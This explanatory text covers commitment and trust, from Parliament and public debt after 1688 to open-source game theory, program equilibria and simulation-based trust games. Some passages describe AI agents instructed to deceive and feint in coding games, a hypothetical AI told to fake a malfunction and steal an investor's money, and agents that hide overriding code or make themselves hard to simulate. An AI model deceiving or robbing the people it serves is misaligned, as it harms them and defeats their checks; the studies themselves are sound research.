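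Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends a narrower version of North and Weingast's claim. He thinks the Stuarts' main problem was that Parliament was reluctant to grant them taxes because it didn't trust them to respect its rights. After 1688 it granted many taxes only for short periods. It gave William the customs revenue for six months at first, whereas James II had received most of his revenue for life. Cox estimates that the threat to let such grants lapse was worth about 7% of the Crown's annual income under James and 69% under William and Mary. Tax receipts, which had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. A government with more tax revenue can carry more debt, so the growth in borrowing may have come as much from Parliament's trust in the king as from lenders' trust in the government.

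The economist Ling-Fan Li studied the debt on which Charles II had stopped payment in 1672. When Parliament authorised payments to resume, the yield on this debt (the return buyers demanded for holding it) fell below its level when Charles was paying the interest. It then quickly approached the return on other investments. Buyers evidently trusted Parliament's promise more than the king's, even after years without interest.

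Sussman and Yafeh's evidence strongly favours the view that lenders came to trust the new constitution gradually over the view that they trusted it fully from the start. On the gradual view, the reforms persuaded people to lend much more, but at high rates until the government had kept paying its debts through several wars.

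## Letting others read one's source code

A good reputation takes time to earn. But a stranger can learn how a computer program with no track record will behave by reading its source code, the written instructions that determine what it does. Open-source game theory is the study of agents that can read each other's code.

### Submitting a program instead of a move

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two charitable funds that each have $10,000 left to spend. Both value the fight against global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If each cleans its own streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. The funds face a Prisoner's Dilemma, like Anna and Ben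 with their exchange by post, and in equilibrium both clean streets.

Suppose that each fund leaves the decision to a computer program, and that each program receives the other's source code before it decides. The funds then choose programs rather than actions, and a Nash equilibrium of this new game is called a program equilibrium. The definition assumes that the program a player shows is the one that runs, so submitting it is a commitment. Unlike in a Stackelberg game, where the leader commits first, both players commit at once, and each commitment can depend on the other.

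The simplest program that takes advantage of this cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used it in the 2004 paper that introduced program equilibrium, and Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the idea to 1980s papers by McAfee and Howard. If Anna and Ben both submit it, each gets 2. If Anna switches to any other program, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 0. Ben's program protects him just by comparing characters, without having to work out what her code does.

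That is also its weakness. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that one changed comment is enough to break the arrangement. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer ignores, but if one program has an extra comment, the two texts no longer match and both programs defect. The same happens if Anna writes hers in Python and Ben writes his in C++. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, Howard wrote his version in BASIC while McAfee wrote his as a mathematical formula, so even the two inventors' programs would have defected against each other. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but then the players would have to know about each other beforehand, which reading code was supposed to make unnecessary.

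### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more flexible program looks at what the opponent's code does instead of how it is written. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call theirs DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Later work calls it DupocBot. It has a fixed limit, *k*, and follows this rule:

1. Go through every possible text of up to *k* symbols.
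2. If one of them is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with this program, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

A proof here is a text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. The axioms can be those of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. Any program can be encoded as a number, so we can use these axioms to prove facts about programs.

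DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, if the proof-length limit *k* is large enough for it to find a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate. It finds no such proof for DefectBot, which always defects, so it defects too. The limit matters because even obvious facts take space to prove. Critch and colleagues note that 10 characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects, while a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, should be plenty.

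Nobody can exploit DupocBot. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and whatever it proves is true if its axioms are true and its rules are sound. It may defect against a program that would have cooperated, because the proof is too long or doesn't exist, but it never cooperates with one that defects. So a player who submits it in Anna and Ben's game can't end up with −1.

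The outcome is much harder to see when both players submit this program. Anna's program searches for a proof that Ben's will cooperate, Ben's searches for a proof that Anna's will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Mintoff saw the same difficulty in Gauthier's constrained maximizers, who might each wait for the other. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the searches would fail and both programs would defect.

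### Löb's theorem and the closing of the circle

In fact both cooperate, provided *k* is large enough. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb showed that a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof in the system, then it is true" only for statements that the system can also prove outright. For example, a system that could prove "if 1 = 2 has a proof in the system, then 1 = 2" could also prove 1 = 2. So a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true.

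The theorem is more useful for statements that would become true if someone proved them. Critch and colleagues mention the logician Raymond Smullyan's example of a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. A patient who knows this and reasons consistently about his own beliefs will come to believe in the cure, and it will work.

"Both programs cooperate" is a statement of this kind. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove the result for FairBot, a version of DupocBot with no limit on the length of proofs. Call the statement C. The argument, with the proof of Löb's theorem included, runs as follows:

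1. From a proof of C, one can quickly derive that each program cooperates. Each program would find its proof and cooperate, so if C is provable, C is true. This follows from the code alone, and the system can prove it.
2. Logicians have a method for writing sentences that refer to themselves. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then C is true".
3. Suppose S is provable. The system can then check the proof of S and so prove that S is provable. Combining this with S itself gives a proof of C, and by step 1, C is true.
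4. Step 3 establishes that if S is provable, then C is true. But that is S, so S now has a proof.
5. Since S is provable, C is true. The system can carry out this whole argument, so there is a proof of C for both programs to find.

The self-referring sentence is a finite text that replaces the endless regress most people expect, in which Anna's program must prove that Ben's program proves that Anna's program proves something, and so on. Defection isn't self-fulfilling in the same way, because DupocBot's code doesn't respond to a proof of defection.

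With a limit on length, the proof has to fit into *k* symbols. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case, which guarantees that the proof fits for every *k* above some threshold. If *k* is too small, both programs defect.

Two DupocBots are also in equilibrium, and each player gets 2. If Anna switched to a program that defects against Ben's, there would be no proof that it cooperates, so Ben's program would defect too and she would get 0. Unlike the copy-matching program, DupocBot can cooperate with a program that isn't identical to it. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

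DupocBot therefore gives others a reason to be predictable. Critch and colleagues stress that an opponent has to cooperate in a way that DupocBot can verify within its limit. DupocBot treats a program that would cooperate, but whose "spaghetti code" is too tangled to analyse, the same way it treats one that would cheat.

### Which outcomes become possible

In a repeated game, patient players can sustain many outcomes that are impossible in a single round, because each can punish the other later. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) describes this result, known as the folk theorem. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart for programs that read each other and play only once. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) states it, a program equilibrium can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimax, the lowest payoff the others can force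 on that player.

In Anna and Ben's game, the minimax payoff is 0, because either player can hold the other to that by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore possible, but so are lopsided bargains. Suppose each program defects unless it recognises the agreed program on the other side. When both do, Anna's cooperates half the time and Ben's always cooperates, so Anna averages 2.5 and Ben 0.5. Ben can't do better by switching, because any other program would get him at most 0.

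The theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes the players will reach. Two copies of DefectBot are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching programs alone. Tennenholtz's proof uses programs that check for an exact match. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that none of the methods sturdier than exact matching, including proof search, is enough to prove the full theorem for games with any number of players.

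### Programs that surprise their designers

DupocBot has a mirror image called CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by the argument above such a proof exists and both programs find it.

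The table gives the payoff to the program in each row when *k* is large.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Critch and colleagues could only conjecture what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the question with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They chose a proof system that treats the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so that exchanging the two throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The exchange also turns each bot into the other, so the same two programs still face each other, but with their positions swapped and every action reversed. This is possible only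 if they take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Even specialists make mistakes about these games. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and they state that it cooperates with CooperateBot. But Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large *k* it defects against everyone. If the program found a proof of the conditional, it would defect, which would make "I cooperate" false and the conditional trivially true. So the conditional is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable, whatever the opponent does.

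Critch and colleagues think that something similar could happen between human institutions. Two companies might each adopt a firm policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, and let the other inspect their rules, culture and staff. They could then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. Nothing enforces the statement, but it triggers both policies and so comes true. If the companies instead cooperate only because they haven't yet found grounds for suspicion, a prediction that they won't cooperate could come true in the same way. Critch and colleagues advise such companies to change their policy before they allow inspection. The formal result applies to companies only by analogy, since they don't reason by formal proof.

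Another shortcoming of DupocBot, at least from its owner's point of view, is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which it could safely exploit. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this by also requiring a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. LaVictoire and colleagues defend the change by comparing CooperateBot to a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse. Nobody feels obliged to return the favour by spreading the virus.

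A limit on proof length may keep PrudentBot from cooperating. To learn that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that DupocBot's search finds nothing, and a proof that no text of *k* symbols works may itself need more than *k* symbols. Whether it does is an open problem in logic. If it does, PrudentBot defects even against its own copy; otherwise the two cooperate.

### Which programs last

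Duclaux and colleagues also asked which programs players would choose from a fixed list of eight, with the same payoffs as Anna and Ben's. Four of the programs are in the table above. The other four decide by working out what the opponent would do against simple test programs. For example, TitForTatBot cooperates with any program that would cooperate with CooperateBot, while OBot cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

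The game has 21 extreme equilibria, and all the others can be built by mixing these. The extreme equilibria fall into three groups.

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each player | Programs that players use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 100% | 2 | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 61% | 1.5 | CooperateBot, OBot and EBot |
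| Full defection | 4 | 0% | 0 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. Including DupocBot can remove the gain from defecting. For example, suppose a player chooses CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot one third. An opponent who submits DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, for an average of 2, which is no better than cooperating. If the player chose DupocBot any less often in this mixture, the opponent would do better by defecting.

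TitForTatBot can do some of this work, but OBot exploits it by cooperating with CooperateBot, which is all that TitForTatBot checks, and defecting against TitForTatBot itself. The mixture with the least DupocBot is 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DupocBot, which is just enough DupocBot to hold OBot to an average payoff of 2.

To see which equilibrium a population would reach, the researchers simulated a process in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived together, and in eight, DupocBot was the only survivor.

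The results of two pairings in the list depend on the open problem about proof length. Under the opposite answer to that problem, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation. With two more programs added, one of which defects only against DupocBot, the figure is 97.5%.

These results are strong for the chosen list, but they are weaker evidence about which programs people would actually write. The payoffs also include no penalty for searching for a proof. With even a small penalty, CooperateBot would do better than DupocBot in a peaceful population and would spread until defection became advantageous again. As written, DupocBot's search is impractically slow, because every extra symbol multiplies the number of texts to try. Duclaux and colleagues worked out its behaviour by proving theorems about it, without running it. Critch and colleagues reply that real software can search more efficiently,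 and that two DupocBots programmed to try the known proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

### Seeing only part of the program

Players rarely see all of each other's code. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, a program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it could be facing. Programs that resemble the real opponent, either in behaviour or in code, get higher probabilities. The transparency level runs from 0, when the probabilities give no information about the opponent, to 1, when they identify it exactly. At 0.5, they remove half of the initial uncertainty on average.

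Each program also has a caution level. At a caution of 0.8, it cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 80% to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it were certain which opponent it faced. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
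| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges, where they cycle and cooperate about a fifth of the time.

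The change is probably abrupt partly because all the programs share one caution level and so tend to change their behaviour together. The abruptness also depends on how the open problem about proof length is resolved. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in separate ranges of lower transparency. The general pattern seems more reliable than the exact figures. More cautious partners need to see more, and partners who insist on certainty need to see everything.

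Even when partial information supports cooperation, a DupocBot that acts on probabilities is no longer safe from exploitation, because its actual opponent may be an unlikely one.

How much a player discloses matters less than whether the disclosure is tied to how she acts. Duclaux and colleagues say a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program she submits, she could replace it with another that looks the same to her opponent but takes any action she likes. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria in which neither randomises over programs are exactly those of the original game without disclosure.

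To prove this, suppose that in an equilibrium of the game with disclosure, Anna's action is not her best reply to Ben's. She could swap in a program that looks the same but takes a better action. Ben's program would receive the same information and act as before, so she would gain, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Both players must therefore be giving best replies, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both defect.

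A company that publishes its rulebook but can overrule it by a private memo is in this position. So is a program whose owner publishes 90% of the code, if the other 10% can override the rest. Readers may learn a great deal about such agents, but nothing that justifies trusting them. The theorem also applies when readers see only how a program behaves in certain tests and its owner can change what it does everywhere else. It does not apply to full disclosure, because readers can then tell any two programs apart.

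### Language models as readers and authors

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this field by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether large language models could read and write such programs.

For the reading test, the researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. Each model was given the code of one strategy at a time and had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers had removed comments and revealing names such as "Tit for Tat". It still scored 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by their labels. Models did worse on programs that involve chance.

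Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores probably understate what current ones can do. But the test was easier than a real encounter in one respect, because the library's code wasn't written to mislead a reader, as code from someone who wanted to be trusted and then cheat would be.

In the writing test, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 played each other over ten stages, and the researchers ran each pairing ten times. At every stage, each agent wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Each program received the other's code when it ran, and an agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

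The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit others and were the only ones to feint with any frequency, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. Agents with cooperative instructions lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, but the agents kept responding to the code they had read. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as independent of the opponent's previous program. So the agents mostly predicted their opponents between stages, when they rewrote their programs, instead of building prediction into the code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple programs close to Tit for Tat, which don't need to read the opponent's code.

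The experiment is a weak test of program equilibrium. Its ten rounds leave room for ordinary reciprocity, which a single round would not. Showing a program also commits a player to very little if the player can replace it at the next stage.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which type of agent would take over if successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive ones were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, the plain payoff-maximisers displaced all the other types. Readable code evidently doesn't guarantee cooperation. The paper cites a 2020 study by Hutter in which agents that were transparent to each other, and learned by trial and error, failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

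Duclaux and colleagues used language models for a harder task, proving what pairs of programs will do. They designed the definitions and the main statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result runs to about 159,000 lines and took around two months. It proves what both programs will do in 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs. The other nine depend on the open problem about proof length. Because a computer checks the proofs, a reader can rely on these predictions without trusting the model that wrote them.

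### Reading a neural network

A language model is a program, but its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. If the owner publishes the weights, anyone can read them all and still not know what the model will do in a given situation. A DupocBot given the weights would almost certainly find no short proof of anything useful, so it would defect.

Critch and colleagues argue that their results don't require agents to write out proofs. An agent could form its beliefs by machine learning, as long as it can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about how such derivations work and how much computation they take. They regard these abilities as part of general intelligence. So a neural network could plausibly read another agent's source code as DupocBot does, but that doesn't make the network itself easier for others to read.

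Tennenholtz's copy-matching program carries over well to neural networks, because comparing two files requires no understanding of either. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that copying is normal for software, and that different people may well use copies of the same agent. Two such agents could check that their weights are identical. But a little extra training to one of them would break the match, just as adding a comment to a program would. The agents would also have to compare their instructions, because the same network can behave very differently under different instructions.

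The theorem on undetectable deviations states the problem most clearly for networks that aren't copies. If a reader can't tell which changes to the weights would turn a reliable partner into a treacherous one, the two networks look the same to that reader, and publishing the weights achieves nothing. Duclaux and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute, will let agents identify the features of a model that affect its conduct. Their simulations suggest that a reader may not need to understand everything, but this evidence comes from only eight short programs.

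Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's set-up avoids the problem by having the network write a short program that makes the decision. Others then need to understand only the program, not the network that wrote it. This works only if the network can't override the program, and only for tasks that a readable program can handle. Simple programs sufficed for the Prisoner's Dilemma but not for the Coin Game, where the agents' code grew more complicated at almost every stage.

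## Letting others simulate or test one's behaviour

Simulating an agent means running or analysing a copy of it to learn what the agent will do. For example, a bank that wants to know how a trading program will react to a crash can copy the program and feed it the prices from a crash. The predictor doesn't have to understand how the agent works, so she can simulate a neural network without being able to interpret its weights. But she needs a faithful copy and a convincing imitation of the situation. She also has to pay for programmers and computing time, so she will simulate the agent only if the result might change her mind.

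### A trust game with an option to simulate

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, start from a story about an investor. Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI does its job, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could instead tell the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

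| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusted Bobble, Bobble would do better by stealing, so Alice walks out in every equilibrium and both get nothing. Parfit's hitchhiker loses his ride in much the same way.

Bobble now shares enough of the AI's code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sealed-off environment. The simulation shows exactly what the AI will do, and the AI either can't tell it is being simulated or can't act on that knowledge. If it cooperates in the simulation, Alice trusts it and ends up with $18,000. If it defects, she walks out and loses only the $7,000.

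In equilibrium, both Alice and Bobble have to randomise. If Bobble were certain to cooperate, Alice would stop paying to check, like the followers who had to pay to see a leader's move.

Let *d* be the probability that the AI defects. On average, Alice gets 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* if she trusts the AI blindly and 25(1 − *d*) − 7 if she simulates it first. Simulating adds a fee of 7 but avoids an average loss of 100*d* from being robbed, so she is indifferent when 100*d* = 7, or when the AI defects 7% of the time.

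Bobble gets 25 from an honest AI whether or not Alice simulates it. Bobble gets 150 from a dishonest AI if Alice trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates it. Bobble is therefore indifferent between the two when Alice trusts blindly one sixth of the time (25/150) and simulates the rest of the time.

In this equilibrium Alice averages 16.25 and Bobble 25, whereas both got nothing before. Theft succeeds only when Bobble defects and Alice trusts it without simulating, which happens about 1.2% of the time. The old equilibrium still exists, though. If Bobble is at least 72% likely to defect, Alice does best to walk out without paying for a simulation, and then Bobble gets nothing whatever it does.

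Alice predicts only when it is worth her while, so Bobble has to leave her a reason to do so. In this she differs from the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who philosophers usually assume will make a prediction.

### Who gains when simulation gets cheaper

Alice does not simulate more often as the cost of simulating falls. The following figures come from repeating the calculation for other costs.

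| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | AI defects | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 of the time | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 of the time | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 5/6 of the time | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| 25 | never | – | 0 | 0 |

Alice has to simulate at a rate that keeps Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft. Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what she pays the programmer, so this rate stays the same when the price changes. Bobble's rate of theft changes instead, because it has to keep Alice indifferent about whether to simulate. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in all such games, a change in the cost of simulation leaves the simulator's strategy as it was and shifts the simulated player's strategy in proportion, except at a finite number of breakpoints where the equilibrium can change abruptly.

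In Alice's game, the breakpoint is a simulation cost of 20. At that cost, Bobble would have to defect 20% of the time to make simulation worth buying, and Alice would gain nothing from the arrangement. Bobble therefore has a strong interest in bringing the cost below 20, perhaps by writing clearer code or paying part of the programmer's bill. Further cuts raise only Alice's payoff, but Bobble might still want them, because an investor who stands to gain almost nothing may well decide not to invest.

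If Bobble paid Alice more than the simulation cost her, she would always simulate. The equilibrium in which she walks out would disappear, and Bobble would be like a leader whose single action the follower always sees. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, doubt that anyone could arrange this in practice, since Alice would be tempted to inspect him only cursorily and keep some of the money. They add that a hostile agent would instead raise the cost of simulation, by withholding details or deliberately making its design hard to analyse.

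### Randomness the simulator cannot foresee

In the first game, Alice's simulation predicts the AI's exact action even if the AI decides by something like a coin toss. This is realistic if the program gets its random numbers from a formula she can rerun. If they come from physical noise, her copy will draw different numbers, so she can learn the odds that the AI will cooperate but not what it will do this time.

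The 2024 paper uses an example to show how much damage this does. Bob sends a robot to do business with Alice. If she trusts it and it cooperates, each gets 20. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. She can also walk away, which leaves both with nothing, or pay 2 to simulate the robot before deciding.

If the simulation revealed the robot's exact action, the two could interact much as Alice and Bobble did. The robot would defect 2% of the time, and Alice would average 17.6 and Bob 20. Now suppose the simulation reveals only the probability of each action, and Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates.

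1. He considers one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice simulates it, she will still trust it, because she expects 18.8 from doing so. Bob's average rises from 20 to 20.8.
2. The same reasoning takes him down to 85%. At that rate Alice expects exactly 2 from trusting the robot, which just covers the cost of the simulation.
3. He needn't stop there. Once Alice has simulated the robot, her 2 is gone whatever she does next, so she will trust any robot that offers her more than nothing. Trusting one that cooperates with probability *p* gives her 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 5/6. Bob can therefore go down to 83.3%, where he averages 33.3.
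4. But Alice can foresee this. Any robot that she would trust after a simulation leaves her with nothing, and she has paid 2 to find that out, so she doesn't simulate.
5. Without simulation, Bob does best with a robot that always defects. Alice walks out, and both get nothing.

Conitzer's leader gained by publishing the odds of her actions, and Bob's robot lets Alice find out its odds in much the same way. But Conitzer's follower saw the odds for free, whereas Alice has to pay to learn them, and she has nothing to pay with if the leader keeps the whole profit. Bob would be better off if he could show Alice that she can reproduce any randomness his robot uses.

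### How partial trust restores cooperation

Bob stays below 83.3% if Alice has a better option for a mediocre robot than trusting it completely or sending it away. As a third option, Kovařík and colleagues let her secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks, which would reduce the profit but also limit what the robot could steal. Her payoff comes first in each cell.

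| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Alice prefers full trust to partial trust as long as 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) is at least 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. At that rate Bob averages 29.4 under full trust. If he lowers *p* any further, Alice switches to partial trust and his average drops to about 11.8, so he keeps *p* at 88.2%. Alice then expects 5.9 from a robot she has simulated, which is enough to pay for the simulation.

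Bob still has to give Alice a reason to simulate, so in equilibrium he usually sends the 88.2% robot but sometimes sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates, then either trusts fully or walks out, depending on what she finds. Otherwise she trusts partially. At a simulation cost of 2, the payoffs imply that Bob sends the always-defecting robot 8% of the time and Alice simulates about 31% of the time. She averages 3.4 and he averages 17.2.

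Both do better than if they stayed apart, but worse than if Alice could foresee the robot's exact action. Their cooperation is also more fragile, because it collapses if the simulation costs more than about 4.8. In the game without partial trust, a simulation that revealed the exact action would be worthwhile at a cost of up to about 16.7.

Partial trust doesn't always help. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it helps if some lower level of trust offers Alice a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does, and if Bob values full trust highly enough. In this example, Alice could gain 10 or lose 25 with partial trust, and gain 20 or lose 100 with full trust.

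The robot must also be unable to see how far Alice trusts it, so she registers the business in secret. If it saw her choice before acting, Bob could have it treat her as badly as possible whenever she chose anything but full trust. He could then reduce her payoff under full trust too, until she got no more than she could secure without him. The paper proves in general that learning the odds of an agent's actions can't create an equilibrium that is better for both sides if that agent sees the simulator's move before acting.

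### Where simulation helps and where it does harm

The first game belongs to a large class in which a lack of trust is the only obstacle. In these games, both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if the player who can be simulated could commit to a single action. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation reveals the exact action and reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game has an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than any without it. The proof assumes that when the simulator has several equally good replies to an action, the other player is also indifferent between them. The result no longer holds if simulation reveals only the odds of each action, as Bob's robot shows. Even then, the 2024 paper finds that simulation can help when the players need to coordinate as well as trust each other but disagree about which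 option is best, for example when they have to choose the same one of several joint projects.

In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. If Alice wins by correctly guessing a number Bob has chosen, Bob wants it to be as hard as possible for her to simulate him.

Simulation can also hurt the player who does it. The 2023 paper gives an example with almost the same payoffs as Conitzer's game. Without simulation, the players choose Up and Left, which gives the first player 1 and the second 2. If the second player can simulate the first for free, there is a new equilibrium in which she counts on him to simulate her and plays Down, as if she had committed to it. She then gets 2 and he gets 1, so he would have been better off if everyone had known that he couldn't simulate her.

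In another example, simulation leaves both players worse off. Alice proposes that she and Bob start a business, which would earn each of them 100. Bob would keep his share in an account with a four-letter password. Alice could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities, and a wrong guess would send her to jail. Without simulation, she doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If she can easily simulate Bob's choice of password, she will learn it and steal his share. Bob foresees this and refuses the proposal.

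Bob can avoid this if he picks the password with a random number generator that Alice can't reproduce. If she simulates him, she then learns only that he chooses passwords at random. The 2024 paper adds a password of this kind to the game with partial trust to construct a case in which learning the odds makes both players better off but learning the exact action does not. Hidden randomness ruined trust in Bob's robot, but here it makes cooperation possible because it keeps his password secret while still letting Alice predict whether he will deal honestly with her.

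An intermediate simulation cost may even be best. The 2023 paper describes a game that is unfair to the simulator if she never simulates and to the other player if she always does. Either can refuse to play, so neither gains unless simulation has a cost that is low enough for the simulator to bear.

A designer probably has no fast, general way to determine whether simulation will improve a given game, because both papers prove that versions of this question are computationally hard for arbitrary games. But for games with typical payoffs, a computer can find all the equilibria quickly if simulation takes few resources and reveals exact actions.

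### Simulations inside simulations

Alice simulates Bob's robot, but the robot doesn't simulate her. Suppose instead that two programs each simulate the other and then copy its action. The first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end, so neither ever acts. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. Each time a program runs, it has a small chance of cooperating immediately without simulating anything, so the chain eventually ends.

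Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study simulations that both agents watch together in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*. Suppose that Anna's and Ben's programs face their Prisoner's Dilemma again. Before they act, a computer plays the game between copies of them and shows them the result. One such simulation does not lead them to cooperate. After watching it, the programs know that they are the real ones and that nobody will see their moves before replying, so they defect.

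The outcome changes if the copies also get a device, which simulates further copies with their own device, and so on. Each device has a 1% chance of failing to run, so the chain ends after 99 simulations on average. The deepest pair acts first, then each pair above watches the one below and acts, up to the real pair. Only the real pair's actions determine the payoffs.

No program can tell which level it is on, and however many simulations it has watched, there is only a 1% chance that it is real. Suppose each program cooperates unless it has seen the other defect in a simulation. A program that defects gets 3 if it is real. If it is a copy, the levels above see the defection and stop cooperating, so the real programs get nothing. Defecting is therefore worth 0.03 on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. The program has this reason to cooperate even if it doesn't care what happens to its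 copies, because both averages count only the real payoff.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an endlessly repeated game in which the deepest simulation is the first round. It therefore shares the drawbacks of a repeated game, in which mutual defection and lopsided bargains are also equilibria. If everyone knows the maximum number of simulations, a program that has watched that many can infer that it is real, so it defects. Cooperation then unravels from there, as the chain store's threats did.

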